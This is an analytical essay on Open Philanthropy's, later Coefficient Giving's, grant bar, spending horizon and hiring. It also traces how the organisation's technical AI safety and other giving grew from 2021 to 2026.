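Karnofsky stressed that falling below the new bar did not make the other 45 per cent bad grants. The bar had risen because other funding had disappeared and there were more good projects to choose from. He expected longtermist spending to stay level or rise, since projects that had lost other funding would replace weaker ones. An organisation whose grant fell below the bar could still lose its funding, however. Asked later about renewals, he said he expected to end support for more grantees than usual,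 but would generally give them time to plan.

Karnofsky called the exercise "very messy" and "pragmatic". In theory, he wrote, a funder should estimate the value per dollar of every present and future grant, then fund each one that beats the weakest grant it would ever make. He had seen several attempts to do this for longtermist grants but did not trust any of them enough to change his decisions. So his team could say which of two AI grants it preferred, but could not reliably estimate how much better that grant was.

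### How fast to spend

Because staff could not derive the bar from the value of the grants, they needed a budget, and for that they asked how much they could spend each year if the money was to last between 20 and 50 years. If capital earns a return *r* each year after inflation, and the funder spends the same real amount at the end of every year, the share of the initial capital that it can spend annually for *n* years is

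*r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*).

With a 5 per cent return, this gives Karnofsky's figures of about 8 per cent for 20 years and about 5.5 per cent for 50 years. A $1 billion fund that spends $80 million a year earns $50 million in the first year, which leaves $970 million. It earns only $48.5 million in the second year, and the shortfall keeps growing until almost nothing is left after year 20. If the fund spends $55 million a year, the shortfall starts at only $5 million and the money lasts until the fiftieth year. If it spends $50 million or less, it never runs out.

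Karnofsky considered the difference between the two horizons "not huge", although the shorter one allows about 45 per cent more spending each year. The division between the portfolios mattered more. He assumed that longtermist work would receive between 30 and 50 per cent of all the money, and its budget would be two-thirds larger at the top of that range than at the bottom. Depending on the horizon and the division, the longtermist budget could be about 1.7 to 4 per cent of Open Philanthropy's total capital a year. Karnofsky acknowledged "a heavy dose of intuition" in the choice of tier 4.

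He set a cautious bar. He wrote that with this bar, spending could roughly double before it was on course to use up the capital in about 20 years. That implies an initial spending rate of around 4 per cent, less than the assumed return, so the capital would have grown. He wanted room to expand because he expected good opportunities to increase faster than the money over the next few years.

This caution is harder to justify for AI, because money saved for the 2040s could come too late to help if transformative AI arrives within the decade. That possibility led Karnofsky to take leave five weeks later. But the arrival date is uncertain, and a funder may do better by waiting until it is clearer which work reduces the risk. These are both reasons to keep a reserve, but they don't determine how large it should be.

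### The request to publish the tiers

Karnofsky gave little public detail about the bar because he had defined it by comparison with grants that his staff knew. An outsider who learned that tier 4 qualified could not tell what a tier 4 grant looked like. A commenter, weeatquince, asked for the full list, which would let founders of new charities see what Open Philanthropy was likely to fund, other donors fill the gaps, and critics challenge the judgements, as they already could with GiveWell's.

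Another commenter, Aleks_K, objected that people would read the list as a ranking of organisations, although staff had ranked individual grants, and that outsiders would not know most of what had gone into each decision. In reply, weeatquince suggested removing the names and exact amounts. Jonas Vollmer proposed letting grantees choose to have their tiers published, and volunteered the Atlas Fellowship. Peter Wildeford volunteered Rethink Priorities, and a commenter called Habryka volunteered Lightcone. Haydn Belfield counted about 142 grants in the period and thought that asking every grantee would take up senior staff's time and might damage relationships. A commenter called Linch joked that he would gladly agree for any organisation he founded, but only if the tier was "pretty good". A voluntary list would probably make the average grant look better than it was, because grantees with low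 tiers could decline to be included.

Vollmer withdrew his proposal a few days later because he expected people to misread the tiers. A commenter called Jason had pointed out that staff made the list quickly and for one purpose, so readers should allow for an error of one tier in either direction. Near the cut-off, an error of that size would decide whether a project got funded, and about 30 per cent of the money was in tier 5. Jason and several others thought that Open Philanthropy should at least tell grantees their own tiers in private. That would have helped organisations judge their chances of renewal without creating a public ranking, but it would not have helped the founders and donors on whose behalf weeatquince had asked.

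## How did the longer-term plans turn out by 2026?

Open Philanthropy probably did not triple its giving by 2025, though it came fairly close. It gave over $400 million in 2021, so tripling would have required over $1.2 billion. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger put the 2025 total at over $1 billion, the most in the organisation's history. If both totals were only just above these round numbers, giving had grown two and a half times. Both figures are rounded minimums, so they don't rule out tripling, but Berger probably would have given a higher figure than "over $1 billion" for a record year if the total had reached $1.2 billion.

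Berger's other figures also imply a 2025 total near $1 billion. He wrote that giving had risen by over 50 per cent in 2025, and that donors other than Good Ventures had supplied over $200 million of it, more than twice their 2024 contribution. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025), he had estimated those donors' share of 2024 giving at about 15 per cent. They gave roughly $100 million that year, so the 2024 total was about $670 million, and a 50 per cent rise brings it to $1 billion. By this estimate, giving fell in 2024 from more than $750 million in 2023. Without the other donors, the 2025 total would be roughly $800 million, twice the 2021 total.

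Open Philanthropy had dropped the target in 2023 because its assets had shrunk, so it did not break a standing commitment. In March 2024 Berger wrote that the assets were about 25 per cent below their level at the end of 2021. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving reported that Good Ventures' assets had risen by roughly 50 per cent since the end of 2023. If the two measures are comparable, the assets were only about an eighth above their 2021 level (0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.13), while yearly giving from them had doubled.

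### The decision to spend more on catastrophic risks

The review of how to divide money between the two portfolios ended with a recommendation to put more into catastrophic risks. Berger said in March 2024 that one reason was the loss of the FTX Future Fund. Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to eventually grant tens of billions of dollars, and its collapse more than halved the expected future funding for the field.

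Where staff lack better data, they assume that the good done by funding grows with the logarithm of the amount. If total funding is *F*, the value of an extra dollar is then proportional to 1/*F*, so halving *F* doubles that value. The tens of billions expected from FTX were never going to arrive, so an extra dollar had always been worth more than Open Philanthropy believed, and it had set its bar for grants too low while counting on that money.

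Berger also thought that AI had become a more important problem and that governments were readier to act on it. Open Philanthropy kept the higher bar it had set after the collapse and aimed to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years if it found enough good grants. It estimated that the supply of grants above the bar had been growing by around 50 per cent a year, though Berger saw early signs of a slowdown. Open Philanthropy cut its support for GiveWell's charities to a planned $100 million a year and gave them $87 million in 2024.

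### Hiring

Karnofsky and Berger had planned to hire more than 30 people in 2022 and over 100 within four years. Berger reported 38 hires a year later. By March 2024 the team had about 110 people, more than double its size two years before, and by the end of that year it had nearly 150, a net gain of around 95 in less than three years. Counting replacements for staff who left, Open Philanthropy probably passed 100 hires well ahead of schedule.

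Open Philanthropy hired too few programme staff for its work on catastrophic risks. Berger found that grants in that portfolio had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while the number of programme staff had only doubled, so each person was handling about three and a half times as much money. "We've hired too slowly," he concluded, and admitted that he had almost missed the chance to bring back Howie Lempel. A high ratio of money to staff becomes a problem when good projects go unfunded because nobody has time to look at them. It is not a fault in itself, and in 2026 Berger was proud that his organisation gave more per employee than most funders of its size.

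The technical AI safety programme was especially short of staff. Ajeya Cotra, who ran it from late 2022, described its history in an October 2023 reply to a reader of *New roles on my team*. Daniel Dewey led the programme at first, and Catherine Olsson had joined him by about 2019. Beckstead later managed both of them and Bergal, who worked on the programme half-time. Dewey, Olsson and Beckstead all left in 2021, and for a while nobody was in charge of the whole programme. Karnofsky handled the larger grants, including those to Redwood Research, and Bergal handled the smaller ones, including the call for alignment projects that Beckstead had started.

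When the two chief executives announced plans in May 2022 to double total giving, their technical AI safety programme had no leader. Cotra began making grants that autumn and almost immediately had to spend all her time on applicants who had lost funding from FTX. She returned to more normal work only in late January 2023, and then gained one colleague through a private hiring round.

Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million for technical AI safety in 2022 and a similar amount so far in 2023. She thought the amount could easily double or more with more staff. But she noted that it was already considerably larger than in the several years before 2022, when the programme had more staff. A staff shortage may therefore have limited spending in 2023, though a larger staff had not by itself led to large grants in the earlier years.

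Peter Favaloro, who co-wrote the 2022 announcement on GiveWell's charities with Berger, gave a similarly mixed account while he was building a second team for technical grants. He agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held the work back too much. But when his colleagues tried to find out what they were missing, they were surprised by how few excellent proposals were ready to fund. This is weaker evidence of a lack of opportunities than it seems. Berger wrote in his 2026 letter that many of the organisation's best grants became possible only after its staff recruited a founder or, in effect, set up the grantee themselves. A funder with one or two people on a subject can't do much of that work.

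### Did technical safety funding fall?

In October 2024 an outside analyst published *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, based on a few hours' work with Open Philanthropy's grants database. The analyst took every grant filed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", removed those for policy, and sorted the rest by subject, mostly going by their titles. Technical grants in 2024 came to $28 million, below a peak in 2022. About 68 per cent of the money was for evaluations and benchmarks, which are tests of what AI systems can do. Excluding these, technical funding fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024.

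The projection was too low. Berger later estimated that technical safety received roughly $50 million in 2024 (he revised this to $46 million in 2026), including about $25 million for benchmarks. That leaves $21 million to $25 million for everything else, about twice the projected amount. The starting point is also doubtful, because $62.1 million is about two and a half times Cotra's estimate for the same year. The analyst counted field building and forecasting as technical work, and may have included the $13.3 million for economic research at MIT. By Open Philanthropy's own estimates, technical funding rose between 2022 and 2024, but whether it rose or fell depends on which grants one counts. Cotra's figure is probably too narrow, since the four technical awards of 2022 that can be traced individually total about $7 million more.

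The analyst also complained that the evaluations the money paid for might show when dangerous systems had arrived without stopping anyone from building them or persuading anyone to act. Berger pointed out in March 2025 that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the benchmarks to check whether AI could help with cyberattacks or with creating pandemics. That shows demand for the tests, but not that anyone would hold back a product because of a bad result.

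The analyst also wanted less money for field building and more for research that makes systems safer now. The best example in favour of field building is MATS, a training programme. It grew out of a student project that Open Philanthropy first funded in 2019, with $250,000, and its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. These figures probably overstate its effect, because it accepts only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants and many of the people it accepts would have entered the field anyway. Berger cites MATS as a success and discloses that his wife works there.

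In March 2025 Berger agreed with the critics' central point, writing that the rate of spending on technical safety had been "too slow" and that his organisation was now catching up. He gave two main reasons. The organisation had struggled to hire qualified senior people, and Favaloro took over the programme in late 2024 after a search for an experienced outsider to run it failed. It had also been disappointed by the results of its earlier technical grants, and had been slow to see that better AI models were making such research more productive by letting researchers test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real systems. Berger admitted to a similar delay in information security, such as protecting AI models from theft, for which nobody in the organisation had been clearly responsible for years.

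Later events suggest that staffing and procedure had mattered a great deal. Favaloro's team published an open call, aiming to award at least $40 million, and simplified the approval of grants made through it. Technical safety funding rose to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. A real shortage of good projects is unlikely to have disappeared in a year. Better models must also explain some of the increase, because they made projects possible in 2025 that would have taught researchers little in 2022.

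### From $168 million to over $1 billion

Emily Oehlsen, who took charge of the AI work in March 2025, published broader totals in September 2026 in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. She reported that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The 2025 total is nearly as large as Open Philanthropy's entire giving in 2021. Her description of these totals does not mention policy grants, so it is unclear whether they are included.

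The table keeps the different counts apart.

| Year | Database analysis: non-policy AI grants, without evaluations | Open Philanthropy's figures for technical safety | Technical safety, security and field building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million | about $25 million | – |
| 2023 | $43.4 million | about $25 million by October | – |
| 2024 | $10.8 million (projected) | $46 million | $168 million |
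| 2025 | – | $157 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | – | – | over $1 billion (expected) |

If the broader total includes all the technical grants, their share of it rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 45 per cent in 2025. Including biosecurity, which received $30 million in 2024 and $65 million in 2025, spending on catastrophic risks more than doubled in one year. Berger had hoped to achieve that over several years.

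These amounts are far above what outsiders expected in 2022. In *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants*, published that July, Vasco Grilo fitted a straight line to the yearly totals of 107 AI grants from 2015 to 2021. The line rose by about $9 million a year after inflation, and he used it to predict $105 million for 2025. The community forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, was $70.4 million. Grilo had only seven yearly totals, and his line explained 42 per cent of the variation between them. With no underlying trend, a slope that steep would still occur by chance about 11 per cent of the time.

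Grilo's forecast covered only grants filed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". It shouldn't be compared with the $351 million, which also includes field building that Open Philanthropy ran as a separate programme. But technical safety alone received $157 million in 2025, one and a half times what Grilo had predicted for technical and governance work together.

Berger did not foresee the next jump in AI giving either. In his March 2026 letter he warned that it might not rise dramatically that year, because staff who were creating new organisations would have less time to enlarge existing grants. Six months later Oehlsen expected nearly three times the 2025 amount. Much of the difference came from very large grants. More than half of the catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million that the organisation had ever made were from 2026. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution,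 a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and exceeded total spending on technical safety in 2025. Redwood Research was to receive more than $70 million over two years, about five times the yearly rate of its 2022 grant.

Oehlsen had also made approval faster. A typical grant now needs the consent of only one person besides the investigator. A $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute was approved 12 days after the first conversation. Speed is valuable if transformative AI may arrive within a few years, as Oehlsen thinks possible. But fewer people get the chance to object, as Berger later thought he should have over Wytham Abbey.

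Oehlsen's second reason for spending faster was that a wave of new donors might arrive, and she wanted grantees to be ready for them. She acknowledged that nobody knew how much they would give, or when. Open Philanthropy had made a similar forecast about FTX and been badly wrong. If the new donors don't appear, organisations that expanded in anticipation could be left short of money, as the Future Fund's grantees were in November 2022, though the very large grants give some of them more time to adjust.

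Staff time was still the main limit in September 2026. Berger planned about 70 hires that year and was competing with AI companies that could pay some candidates millions of dollars a year. Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson had left in 2025. Berger wanted to rebuild a research team that could turn broad ideas about AI into plans for grants, something the 2021 worldview reports had not done.

Spending on global health grew just as abruptly. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* described the increase, from $175 million, as "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". Four months later Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced even larger yearly sums and attributed the acceleration mainly to Moskovitz and Tuna's wish to give faster. By then $373.4 million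 of the 2026 allocation had been granted. Those grants, the $1 billion expected for AI and the more than $150 million already committed to biosecurity bring the 2026 total to over $1.5 billion, before counting any other programme. On those figures, Coefficient Giving has more than tripled its 2021 giving, a year later than planned.
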